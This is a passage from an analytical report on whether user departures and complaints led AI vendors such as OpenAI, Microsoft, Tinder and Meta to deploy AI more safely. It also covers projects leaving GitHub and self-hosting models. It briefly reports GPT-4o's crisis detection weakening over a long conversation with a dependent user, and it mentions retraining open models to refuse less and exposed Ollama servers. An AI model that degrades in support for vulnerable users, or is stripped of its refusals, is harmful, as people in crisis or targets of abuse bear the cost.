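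There is no good evidence of large losses in either case. Almost all of ChatGPT's users moved to the newer models, though many were switched by default, and Character.AI's revenue grew. A vendor might still weaken a safeguard if it *expects* users to leave, or if the few who complain are customers it particularly wants to keep.

### Why a small group of subscribers can carry weight

GPT-4o's admirers were such customers. If 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, each subscriber brings in 20 times the subscription revenue of the average user. A hundred thousand subscribers who threaten to cancel therefore put as much of that revenue at risk as two million randomly chosen users who threaten to leave.

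Users attached to a chatbot are normally unlikely to switch, but removing GPT-4o changed that because their attachment was to that one model. Without it, they had much less reason to keep paying OpenAI instead of a rival. They were also vocal. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before OpenAI retired the model, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. By contrast, people who might benefit from better crisis detection are unlikely to organise a campaign for it, since few of them know that they will need it.

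The users' objections delayed the model's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. The delay presumably cost OpenAI little, because the model already existed and OpenAI could charge for access to it.

The most attached customers may include some of the people most at risk. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks a friendly chatbot can help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users had come to rely on GPT-4o as their support system and might grieve for it. In one of the scripts that Keeman and Keeman used, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot. On that script, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell from 10 in its first reply to 4 in its eighth, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. A real customer like this retiree would open the app every day, renew the subscription and protest if the model changed.

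## Self-hosting and community-run services

Any count of people who host their own software mixes those who want to keep using AI with the many who want less of it or weren't thinking about AI at all. GPT-4o's most devoted users wanted a model that no company could alter or withdraw, and some of them tried to run one at home. Moving family photographs from Google to a home server leaves Google's AI features behind, but someone who replaces ChatGPT with an open-weight model on a gaming computer has only left the vendor and is still using AI.

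### Files, photographs and office software

Nextcloud, which stores files and shared documents, and Immich, which organises photographs, are free programs that can replace services such as Google Drive and Google Photos. People can install them without registering, so their makers can't fully count their users. A count of installations would also treat a ministry's server and an abandoned experiment alike, and it wouldn't show whether people installed the software to avoid AI. Immich itself uses machine learning to recognise faces, but runs it on the owner's server.

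Public bodies publish more reliable figures. In October 2025 the government of Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, announced that it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's e-mail software to open-source replacements. It wants to depend less on large technology firms and spend less on licences, and would have both reasons even without Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

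### Why projects leave GitHub

Programmers leave a better record of their motives, because open-source projects usually explain a move in public. Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which has its own Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Some have moved to Codeberg, a non-profit host in Berlin. Codeberg runs the servers, so these projects aren't self-hosting, but Codeberg's members elect its leaders and vote on its rules.

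The programming language Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg in November 2025. The Zig Software Foundation's main complaint in *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) was about GitHub Actions, the service that automatically tests new code. The service seemed to choose jobs at random, and the queue grew so long that even changes to Zig's main version went untested. The foundation didn't want to spend donations on extra hardware to work around this. It also blamed breaches of its ban on AI-written contributions partly on GitHub's promotion of a Copilot feature for filing bug reports. It expected fewer breaches after the move, but called this "a bonus".

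Zig's announcement also connects the bugs to AI, suggesting that Microsoft's staff neglected Actions after GitHub's chief executive told people to "embrace AI or get out". If so, AI drove Zig away indirectly, and being able to turn Copilot off would not have kept it on GitHub. But the foundation offers no evidence for the connection, and it dates the start of GitHub's decline to its sale to Microsoft seven years earlier.

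Gentoo, a Linux distribution, gives AI as its main reason for leaving GitHub. Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub* quotes its explanation, "mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories". heise online's *Too much Copilot* reports that Gentoo has since opened a presence on Codeberg as part of a gradual migration. Gentoo could leave easily because it hosts its main code and bug tracker itself and used GitHub for copies and for contributions from outsiders. In the same statement, Gentoo announces weekly versions that run inside Windows, so it isn't boycotting Microsoft.

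Other projects moved for reasons unrelated to AI. *Trajectools is moving to Codeberg* (Graser, 2025) cites European infrastructure, privacy and a non-profit host as reasons for moving a tool that analyses movement data. Eighteen months later, in *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg*, Graser (2026) had noticed GitHub's performance decline further and planned to move the remaining projects too. *Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg* sets out a move by Guix, another Linux distribution, from Savannah, an older free-software host, not from GitHub.

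### How many have moved

Codeberg has grown fast from a small base. In November 2023 it reported 401 members and just over 100,000 projects (Codeberg, 2023). By late 2025 it had 1,208 members, more than 300,000 repositories (folders that hold a project's code and history) and more than 200,000 user accounts. An introduction to its 2026 budget mentions 1,691 paying members.

GitHub had more than 180 million users in October 2025 and had gained 36 million of them in a year, according to heise online's *GitHub*. That is about 100,000 a day, so GitHub gains as many users in two days as Codeberg has accounts. Both totals include dormant accounts, and many people must have accounts on both sites. Almost 80% of GitHub's new users tried Copilot in their first week.

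GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) calls 2026 "a record year of growth" and reports new highs for commits and pushes, the changes that programmers save and upload. An AI agent can make hundreds of these in a day, so these counts, like Statcounter's page views, are a poor measure of how many people have stayed.

So few projects leave GitHub partly because their contributors are there. Maganti (2026), in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, argues that plenty of sites can store code, but GitHub also gives projects shared identities, habits and ways for people to find them. Zig worried about money because a large part of its donations came through GitHub's sponsorship system, and it had to ask donors to move to another service. It left its old bug reports on GitHub and numbered new ones from 30,000 so that no two would share a number.

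### Codeberg restricts AI

In July 2026, Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 to bar projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. They also approved a promise never to train AI on users' work. About half of the active members voted, so some 500 people set a rule for more than 200,000 accounts, though Codeberg's users still have far more say than GitHub's.

Codeberg's reasons mostly concern costs and community. Some AI-written projects have one developer and almost no users, yet use as much storage and testing time as the largest community projects. AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect web pages for training, try to read every page on the site, which slows it down and takes up the administrators' time. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700, which it blames on demand from AI. The crawling and the higher drive prices are externalities, so a project can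 leave GitHub to get away from AI and still find its new host slower and more expensive to run because of it.

Codeberg's restriction on AI-written content aims for less AI rather than safer deployment, and users who object to it have started to leave. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that Helium, a web browser, removed its copies from the site after it adopted the restriction and banned cryptocurrency projects. The programmer Armin Ronacher wants GitHub to face competition, preferably from associations like Codeberg. But in *Codeberg Divides* (2026), he objects that he could not say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written, and he expects moderates to leave. Codeberg says it won't delete projects en masse and will probably tolerate small experiments. A month later, SourceHut (2026), another independent host,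 decided to change its own terms over AI.

If more hosts follow, people who dislike AI may gather on a few small sites while everyone else stays on GitHub. GitHub would then receive fewer objections to Copilot from its own users, much as the Nigerian railway received fewer complaints after shippers switched to lorries.

Moving to a European host doesn't end dependence on American firms either. On 18 November 2026 Codeberg (2026) announced that its web address had vanished from its account with NameSilo, the American company that registered it. According to OpenNET's *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026), Codeberg had paid for the address until July 2028, and it was working again for some users the same day. heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) traces the outage to what was apparently an e-mail from the United States. During the outage, Zig and Guix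 were unreachable on Codeberg, their new host.

### Keeping the AI and leaving the vendor

People who want AI without a vendor can use a program such as Ollama, which downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own computer. Its popularity is hard to measure. GitHub lists Ollama among the most active open-source projects, but that reflects activity by its developers rather than how many people use it.

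Download counts overstate the number of users. A hobbyist who tried four models in two sizes each and later updated all of them would make 16 downloads. A software team that tested its product on a freshly wiped machine 50 times a day, downloading the model each time, would make 1,500 a month. A hundred such hobbyists and one such team would produce 3,100 downloads. A download also doesn't mean that anyone has cancelled a subscription. A better measure would be to ask a random sample of adults whether they had run a model on their own computer in the past week, and whether they had stopped paying for another one.

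The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones, which only their makers can run. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in mid-2026, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The gap was nearly ten months around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

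But almost nobody can run these models at home. The memory a model needs is roughly

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or 44 graphics cards of 32 gigabytes each. One such card can comfortably hold a model of 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size. A home user is therefore more than three months behind. They could rent a server big enough for Kimi, but another company would hold their data.

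Basic use of a self-hosted model takes little skill. The user installs Ollama, picks a model that fits in the computer's memory and starts typing. Letting the model search the web or read a folder of documents takes more work. So does using it from a phone, which also means opening the computer to outside connections.

### What it costs to replace a $20 subscription

Assume that the computer draws 400 watts while the model is running, that the user runs it for two hours a day, and that electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The monthly bill is

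0.4 × 2 × 30 × $0.18 = $4.32,

so giving up a $20 subscription saves $15.68 a month. If suitable hardware adds $2,000 to the price of a computer, the user breaks even after about ten and a half years. To break even in three years, the extra hardware would have to cost less than $565. Codeberg's experience suggests that prices are moving the wrong way, since it reports steep rises for memory as well as drives.

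Someone who already owns a powerful gaming computer saves money from the first month. A family of four who share one machine and cancel four subscriptions might also save, recovering the $2,000 in under three years. But they would all have to accept a weaker model. A writer at Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, still pays for the best closed one. Most people won't save money by running a model at home, so their reason has to be privacy, control or curiosity.

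### What self-hosting does to safety

Self-hosting prevents anyone at a company from reading users' conversations, which is the protection that users in Zou's survey valued most. It also prevents vendors from training on those conversations, putting adverts in the answers or suddenly replacing the model. A person who wants help understanding medical letters can avoid several risks by running a model offline.

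Self-hosting also means losing the administrators who look after the system. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists five security fixes released in November for Forgejo, the free software behind Codeberg. One flaw let an attacker with a specially made key log in as another user on certain servers. Another revealed the names of a project's files to people without permission to read its code. Codeberg's administrators can install such fixes for everyone who uses the site, but a person who runs Forgejo at home has to find out about them and install them.

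Large companies have their own failures. Nesbitt also describes an attack that month in which malicious code reached visitors to the websites of 178 organisations, including GitHub's commercial rival GitLab, through a shared supplier. A home server would have escaped that attack. It is a smaller target, though usually less well guarded.

Owners can also expose a model to the internet by mistake. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but people change this setting to reach it from elsewhere, sometimes without adding a password. *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS and Censys, 2026) reports that scans over 293 days found about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries that strangers could reach. Nearly half could use tools, which may let a model run code or contact other systems. The count is cumulative, so some of those servers had probably shut down before the scans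 ended. Even so, a stranger who finds one can use it to write fraudulent e-mails at the owner's expense, and no company is watching for abuse.

A vendor can ban a user who asks for help writing a computer virus. If the same person runs an open-weight model at home, nobody else sees the request, and a skilled user can retrain the model to refuse much less often. Most self-hosters have no such plans, and their leaving makes little difference to other people's safety, but the few who do are the users a vendor would most want to monitor.

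### Home-made copies of GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users couldn't download the model because the company had never released its parameters, but OpenAI still sold developers access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were setting up versions on their own computers, using the original GPT-4o to train them. One way to do this is to collect thousands of GPT-4o's replies and train an open-weight model to produce similar ones.

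A self-hosted model trained to imitate GPT-4o can pick up its tone without its other abilities. If a user trains the model on 2,000 favourite exchanges, most will be affectionate or funny, and few will show how to answer someone who hints at suicide. Even a perfect copy would share GPT-4o's weakness at detecting crises, and its owner has deliberately stopped using the OpenAI models that detect them better.

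The owner gains a companion that no company can take away, which spares them a second loss like the one in February. But if they grow more dependent on it, no company will notice or update it to steer them towards other people. Nobody has published a count of these copies. There may be only a few, since building one takes far more skill than installing Ollama.

### What the vendor sees

Zig and Gentoo both explained publicly why they moved, so GitHub can see their reasons. It could respond to Zig by repairing Actions and to Gentoo by letting projects switch Copilot off, but it can do little for people who want a European non-profit. None of the projects that explained their moves asked GitHub to make Copilot's code less likely to harm the people who depend on it. GitHub also has little commercial reason to worry about losing these projects, since it added 36 million new users in a year.

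Some of these exits are hard to see in the figures. When Graser moved Trajectools, its GitHub copy stayed open to changes, so GitHub could still count it as an active project. Google loses no subscription when a household moves its photographs off a free account. OpenAI can see that somebody has cancelled ChatGPT, but not whether they now run a model at home, pay for Claude or have given up chatbots.

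Open-weight models probably put pressure on vendors' prices, since a business customer can threaten to run one instead. In Tsoy's model, such a threat lowers what customers pay but doesn't change what the provider spends on safety. The people who copied GPT-4o had to buy the replies they trained on, so their protest against OpenAI would have appeared in its accounts as new revenue from developers, and could even have looked like good news to the company.

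## What vendors changed under pressure

A vendor that can't tell why users left may still change its product, because it also reads what people write about the product. Microsoft has twice changed its plans for AI in Windows after people objected, in 2024 to a feature that records the screen and in 2026 to its Copilot buttons. It made a different kind of change each time.

### Recall before its release

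Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers due to go on sale on 18 June. Recall regularly takes pictures of the screen, and AI on the PC makes them searchable. Someone can type "sofa" to find a shop page they viewed last week. Recall closely resembles the invented screen assistant from the start of this report, except that it keeps its pictures on the user's own machine.

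Researchers who examined a test version found unencrypted screenshots and a database stored as plain text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that demonstrated the weakness. On 7 June Microsoft announced a first set of changes. Six days later it postponed the general release and said that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get Recall first. In September it described the rebuilt version in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024):

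- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on during setup, and the user can remove it from Windows.
- Recall encrypts every picture and keeps the keys in an isolated part of the computer's memory, which even an administrator can't read.
- Opening Recall requires Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint, and access expires after a while.
- A filter, on by default, is meant to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the pictures.

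When the new version reached Insiders, Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested its filter for sensitive information. The filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops, but it failed when he typed a card number into Notepad beside the words "Capital One Visa", when he entered a social security number in a PDF loan application, and when he filled in a home-made web form that asked for a credit card. Piltch chose these cases to look for failures, so they don't show how often the filter fails, but the loan application is a realistic case.

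The encryption did better, as Piltch couldn't open the database or the picture files. But once he had set up Windows Hello, a four-digit PIN also worked, and he could view the timeline from another computer through a remote-access program. Microsoft says it allows the PIN so that users with a broken sensor don't lose their data.

Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025. A year later, Hagenah reported that an ordinary user account was enough to extract its contents, and Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026) places the weakness in how Recall delivers data to the user, not in how it stores it. The rebuilt version therefore protects stored files much better than the first, but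 researchers still dispute how well it protects data while the owner is signed in.

Making Recall opt-in may have reduced harm more than any of the engineering changes. Suppose 90 of every 100 owners would have left it on if it had been on by default with an off switch deep in the settings, but only 20 turn it on when asked. Then 70 more people have no screenshots to steal, even if the filter never works.

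Microsoft's changes gave Recall users more control than they gave other people who appear in the screenshots, such as a friend who sends the user a private message. Microsoft designed the filter to catch card numbers and passwords, not private messages, and nobody asks the friend whether to turn Recall on.

Users leaving can't explain these changes, because Microsoft announced them before any customer had Recall to abandon. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft wrote that it had heard "a clear signal" even before the release. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* connects the changes to criticism from privacy and security experts. Criticism is therefore the best explanation. Fear of losing buyers probably helped, since Recall was one of the main attractions of a new kind of PC that Microsoft was about to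 sell. Microsoft had also declared in early May that security was its top priority, so a plain-text database would have been embarrassing.

The researchers' criticism was unusually easy to act on. On users' behalf, they had noticed the risk, traced it to the product, and told Microsoft what was wrong. Microsoft could hardly have addressed a complaint about an unencrypted database with a cosmetic change such as moving an icon.

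### Fewer Copilot buttons

In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, wrote on X that it was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks. Many users replied that they wanted it to be faster and more reliable. In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter to Insiders dated 20 March, Davuluri promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with four programs. By early May, these were the results:

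| Program | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
| Snipping Tool, for screenshots | Removed the "Ask Copilot" button |
| Photos | Removed the "Ask Copilot" button |
| Notepad | Renamed the Copilot menu "Writing Tools" and kept its functions |
| Widgets, small panels of news and weather | Began testing quieter default settings |

Microsoft announced the first three changes on 1 May in *Windows quality update* (2026). When it discussed Widgets, both there and in July, it covered notifications and the news feed but didn't mention removing Copilot.

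Notepad's AI still writes, summarises and rewrites text, as Mayank Parmar found when he tested it for Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026). Neowin's *Microsoft begins removing Copilot from Windows 11 apps* (2026) reports that Microsoft also renamed the settings heading that contains the off switch, from "AI features" to "Advanced features". Users who want to turn off Notepad's AI may now have more trouble finding the switch. Dropping the word "AI" may also reassure buyers like those in the Washington State University experiments.

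The new Notepad and Snipping Tool had reached ordinary users by 26 April, five weeks after the letter. Many of the other improvements were still with Insiders on 31 July, when Microsoft reported in *Windows quality* (2026) that they would start to reach other PCs in the autumn. On Copilot, Davuluri referred to the changes from May and listed no new removals. One of the four new priorities was making it easier to control programs by voice.

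Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) reports that the head of Microsoft's Xbox games division announced plans to wind down Copilot on phones and stop developing it for consoles. Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, wrote in support that Microsoft had to remove it "from places where it doesn't live up to its promise", then deleted the post.

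But Microsoft kept working on AI that users see less of. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft stops aggressive AI push on Windows 11*, which relays reporting by Windows Central, lists AI search and a workspace for agents among the projects going ahead. Microsoft also still planned to put optional agents on the taskbar. An agent that can open files and act on them could do far more damage than a button in a screenshot tool, so the retreat made AI less prominent in Windows but did not necessarily make Windows safer.

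### What caused the retreat

Microsoft attributes the changes to complaints, which clearly shaped the list. Only one of the seven immediate promises in the March letter concerned AI. The others included a movable taskbar and fewer forced restarts, which users had requested for years. But complaints alone don't explain the timing. Microsoft had already faced over 18 months of criticism for spreading Copilot through Windows, according to ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* (2026), so something else probably changed in early 2026.

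Helm (2026), an analyst who has followed Microsoft for more than 25 years, suggests in *Windows 11 To Get a 2026 AI Tax Break* that two events "might have" prompted the change. Early in the year, a faulty Windows update broke many PCs, and Microsoft had to withdraw it twice. Then figures for the holiday season confirmed that AI features and Copilot+ PCs had not raised sales of new Windows computers.

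The faulty updates also harmed Copilot's reputation. Windows 11 had a series of bugs in 2025, the same year Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software wrote 20 to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Windows Latest reports that users connected the two and blamed AI for the bugs. They may have been wrong, but Microsoft could still expect to lose more goodwill over a bug if the screen was full of Copilot icons.

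The disappointing sales put a different kind of pressure on vendors than users leaving does. If the invented vendor's AI feature earned five cents a user instead of $1, the share of users who would have to leave to make the feature worth dropping would fall from about 9.1% to 0.5%. A company that learns that AI doesn't sell computers therefore has reason to remove an irritating button even if it expects to lose very few users over it.

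Microsoft may also have removed the buttons because few people used them. It hasn't said how often people clicked them, but Andreou's deleted post suggests that the results were poor. Pureinfotech, citing Windows Central's sources, also reports that Microsoft thought Recall had not worked out as intended and was considering a different form or name for it. If so, the safer version of Recall had not won over many of the people who disliked the first one.

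Evidence that users actually left is weaker. Windows Latest argues that Apple's $599 laptop, the MacBook Neo, forced Microsoft to act, and that "millions" of people with old Windows 10 machines switched to it, but the site gives no source for that number. Microsoft counts more than a billion Windows users, so even ten million departures would be less than 1%. Linux's growth on Steam since 2024 is also small compared with Windows' share, and not all of it came from people avoiding AI.

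Microsoft seems to have worried about losing users. Nadella told analysts that the company was doing "foundational work to win back fans" of Windows, Xbox, Bing and Edge. Someone can resent Windows for years and still use it at work, so losing fans doesn't necessarily mean losing users. But Microsoft would have had less reason to talk about winning anyone back if it had felt sure of its customers.

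Microsoft's fear that users would leave therefore explains its 2026 retreat better than actual departures do, and poor sales meant it had little to lose by retreating. Microsoft learned from complaints which changes people wanted. Most of the complaints it heard were about clutter and slowness, which gave it reason to make Windows tidier and faster but little reason to look for hidden risks in its agents.

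### Where Copilot kept growing

Microsoft did not change its approach to business customers. More than 20 million people now have a paid business subscription to Copilot, about five million more than a few months earlier. Nadella says they use it each week about as much as Outlook. Employers usually buy these subscriptions, so some of the 20 million may dislike Copilot as much as the people who mocked it on X. A few large customers could also have cancelled while the total grew, but there is no sign of a general loss in these figures.

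Businesses objected to the Copilot app on computers they manage, and Microsoft responded by testing a way for administrators to uninstall it. According to ITPro, the preview let administrators remove the app only if the employee had not used it in the previous 28 days.

This difference between home and business users fits two explanations. Microsoft may have cut back AI where people can leave most easily, as Xbox players can, and kept it where a whole company would have to switch. Or it may have kept the product that customers pay for. Microsoft lost little or no revenue by removing Copilot from Snipping Tool, but would have lost a great deal by removing it from business subscriptions.

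### Photographs altered without asking

Two consumer companies withdrew AI image features in July 2026. One was the dating app Tinder, whose Photo Enhance feature automatically edited profile photographs to make them clearer and better lit, and let users restore the original, according to Tinder's *Photo Enhance*. Jeni Rubin opened the app after a month away and found an edited photograph of herself. "Those are not my teeth," she said in an interview quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*. A writer for an Australian newspaper found the setting already switched on, according to Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*.

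Other users reported lighter skin, missing freckles and new hairlines. Tinder paused the feature in 13 US states while it reviewed the edits and worked on its safeguards, according to *When AI tries to improve us*. Some people had reportedly deleted their profiles. Tinder defended itself with figures from internal testing, in which more than 90% of users kept the edited picture and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate.

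Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The edit was automatic, so "kept" includes everyone who never noticed it, much like the people in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues who forgot they were still using Bing. Tinder's help page also describes a request for feedback only for people who reject an edit. If 8% rejected it, 0.5% of all recipients would be about one in sixteen of the people Tinder asked.

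Tinder's overall usage shows no sign of a mass departure. *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), from Tinder's owner, Match Group, reports that daily users were 4% below the previous year's level in the second quarter and nearly 2.5% below it in July, the fifth monthly improvement in a row. Revenue from Tinder's users fell by 1% in the quarter, to $457 million, and the number of paying users fell by 5%, to 8.5 million. But Tinder said the tool had affected only a small number of people. If it had reached 1% of users and one in twenty of those had left, Tinder would have lost 0.05% of its users, too few to show up in these figures.

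Tinder acted on complaints without a visible loss of users. It may also have feared that distrust would spread, because a dating app depends on people believing one another's photographs. A false picture also harms the people who see it, and they can't undo the edit. Meanwhile, Match Group is testing other AI tools for building profiles.

Meta's reversal was faster. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator in its chatbot that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. The function was on by default for those accounts (Identity Theft Resource Center, *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, 2026), and Meta didn't notify the people depicted. Privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities objected (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by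 Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, reports that Meta conceded on 10 July that the function "missed the mark" and withdrew it, and also mentions criticism from a Hollywood union.

Meta could not have learned much from three days of subscription or usage data, so voice is again the most likely reason it dropped the tagging tool. Voice protected outsiders in this case, because the people at risk were those in the pictures, not those making them. They had a union and well-known people to speak for them, unlike most people whose messages end up in a stranger's screenshots. Meta kept the rest of Muse Image, and PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* reports that Meta planned to open the generator to advertisers within weeks.

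Other companies continued with similar features. Creative Bloq's *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images* (2026) describes a game developer who bought adverts on Reddit and found that the site had generated fake screenshots from the uploaded ones. The developer didn't have to use them, but worried about adding them with one careless click. Amazon sellers complained of AI images that appeared in their listings and misrepresented their goods. In the same week, Amazon announced that it would show shoppers more AI-generated images.

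### Duolingo's slower growth

Duolingo, the language-learning app, is a rare case of a chief executive linking a backlash over AI to user growth. In a memo published in April 2025, Luis von Ahn declared the company "AI-first" and said it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. People announced on social media that they were deleting the app. Von Ahn later told investors that the backlash was one reason user growth had come in at the low end of the company's forecast.

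Duolingo's daily users grew 49% year over year in the first quarter of 2025, 40% in the second and 36% in the third. Growth had already been slowing before the memo, though less sharply, and daily users still rose from 46.6 million to 47.7 million in the second quarter. Revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier in both the second and third quarters. The backlash may therefore have kept away some new or returning users without shrinking Duolingo's user base or income.

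Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, responded to the backlash by saying that AI would not replace the company's employees. Duolingo made its social media posts less provocative but didn't abandon its plans for AI. Most of the anger was about people's jobs, so making the app safer would not have addressed it.

### The cases side by side

The table codes each case as safer deployment, less AI, or more control, according to what happened to the AI function or plan that people complained about. A clearer way to decline a function counts as more control, while a new name or an apology counts as no change. A case gets two codes if the vendor made two of these kinds of changes.

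| Case | Complaint | Evidence of exit | Vendor's change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 | Unprotected screenshots | None possible before release | Encryption, sign-in, filter, off by default | Safer deployment, more control |
| Copilot in Windows, 2026 | Clutter, while bugs went unrepaired | Small at most | Two buttons removed, one menu renamed | Less AI |
| Copilot for business | Hostility to the brand | None visible; subscriptions grew | Expansion continued | No change |
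| Tinder's Photo Enhance | Faces altered without consent | A few reports of deleted profiles | Paused in 13 states | Less AI |
| Meta's Instagram tagging | Likenesses used without consent | No data for the three days | Function withdrawn | Less AI |
| Reddit's and Amazon's AI images | Misleading pictures nobody requested | No data | None reported | No change |
| Duolingo's "AI-first" plan | Replacement of contractors | Slower growth in daily users | Explanations and milder posts | No change |
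| Firefox | Plan for an "AI browser" | No reliable count | AI Controls | More control |
| Microsoft 365 plans in Australia | Hidden plan without Copilot | Some customers started to cancel | Plan disclosed, refunds offered | More control |
| Copilot in the US House | Possible data leaks | Staff barred from using it | Version with stronger protection, already planned | Safer deployment |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Surveillance, weapons, politics | More uninstalls, slightly fewer daily users | Stricter wording on surveillance | Safer deployment |
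| GPT-4o, 2025 | Removal of a favourite model | Number of cancellations unknown | Model restored for paying users | None of these |
| Copilot on GitHub | Pressure to use it | A few projects left | None reported | No change |

The coding of some cases depends on what counts as the function. Meta's case is coded as "less AI" because people objected to the tagging, which Meta removed. If the whole image generator were the function, the code would be "safer deployment". The people in the pictures are better off either way. GPT-4o fits none of the categories because its users were asking for more of an AI model, and that model later did worse than a newer one at detecting crises.

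In all three cases where deployment became safer, someone with expertise had already identified a specific fault. Security researchers did this for Recall, the House's cybersecurity office did it for Copilot, and Anthropic's chief executive described the gap in surveillance law four days before OpenAI changed its wording. None of the cases began with large numbers of users leaving. The House did leave Copilot, but it was a single customer and it gave its reason. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since Microsoft was already planning the version that the House received.

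The table can't be used to estimate how often pressure works, because journalists are more likely to report a reversal than an ignored complaint. Suppose vendors receive 100 serious complaints about AI features and reverse course on ten. If journalists report eight of the reversals but only nine of the 90 refusals, a reader of those 17 cases will conclude that vendors reverse course nearly half the time. A fairer count would start from the complaints. Microsoft could randomly sample a few hundred AI complaints from its Feedback Hub, where Windows users submit them, and a year later publish what it had done about each one.
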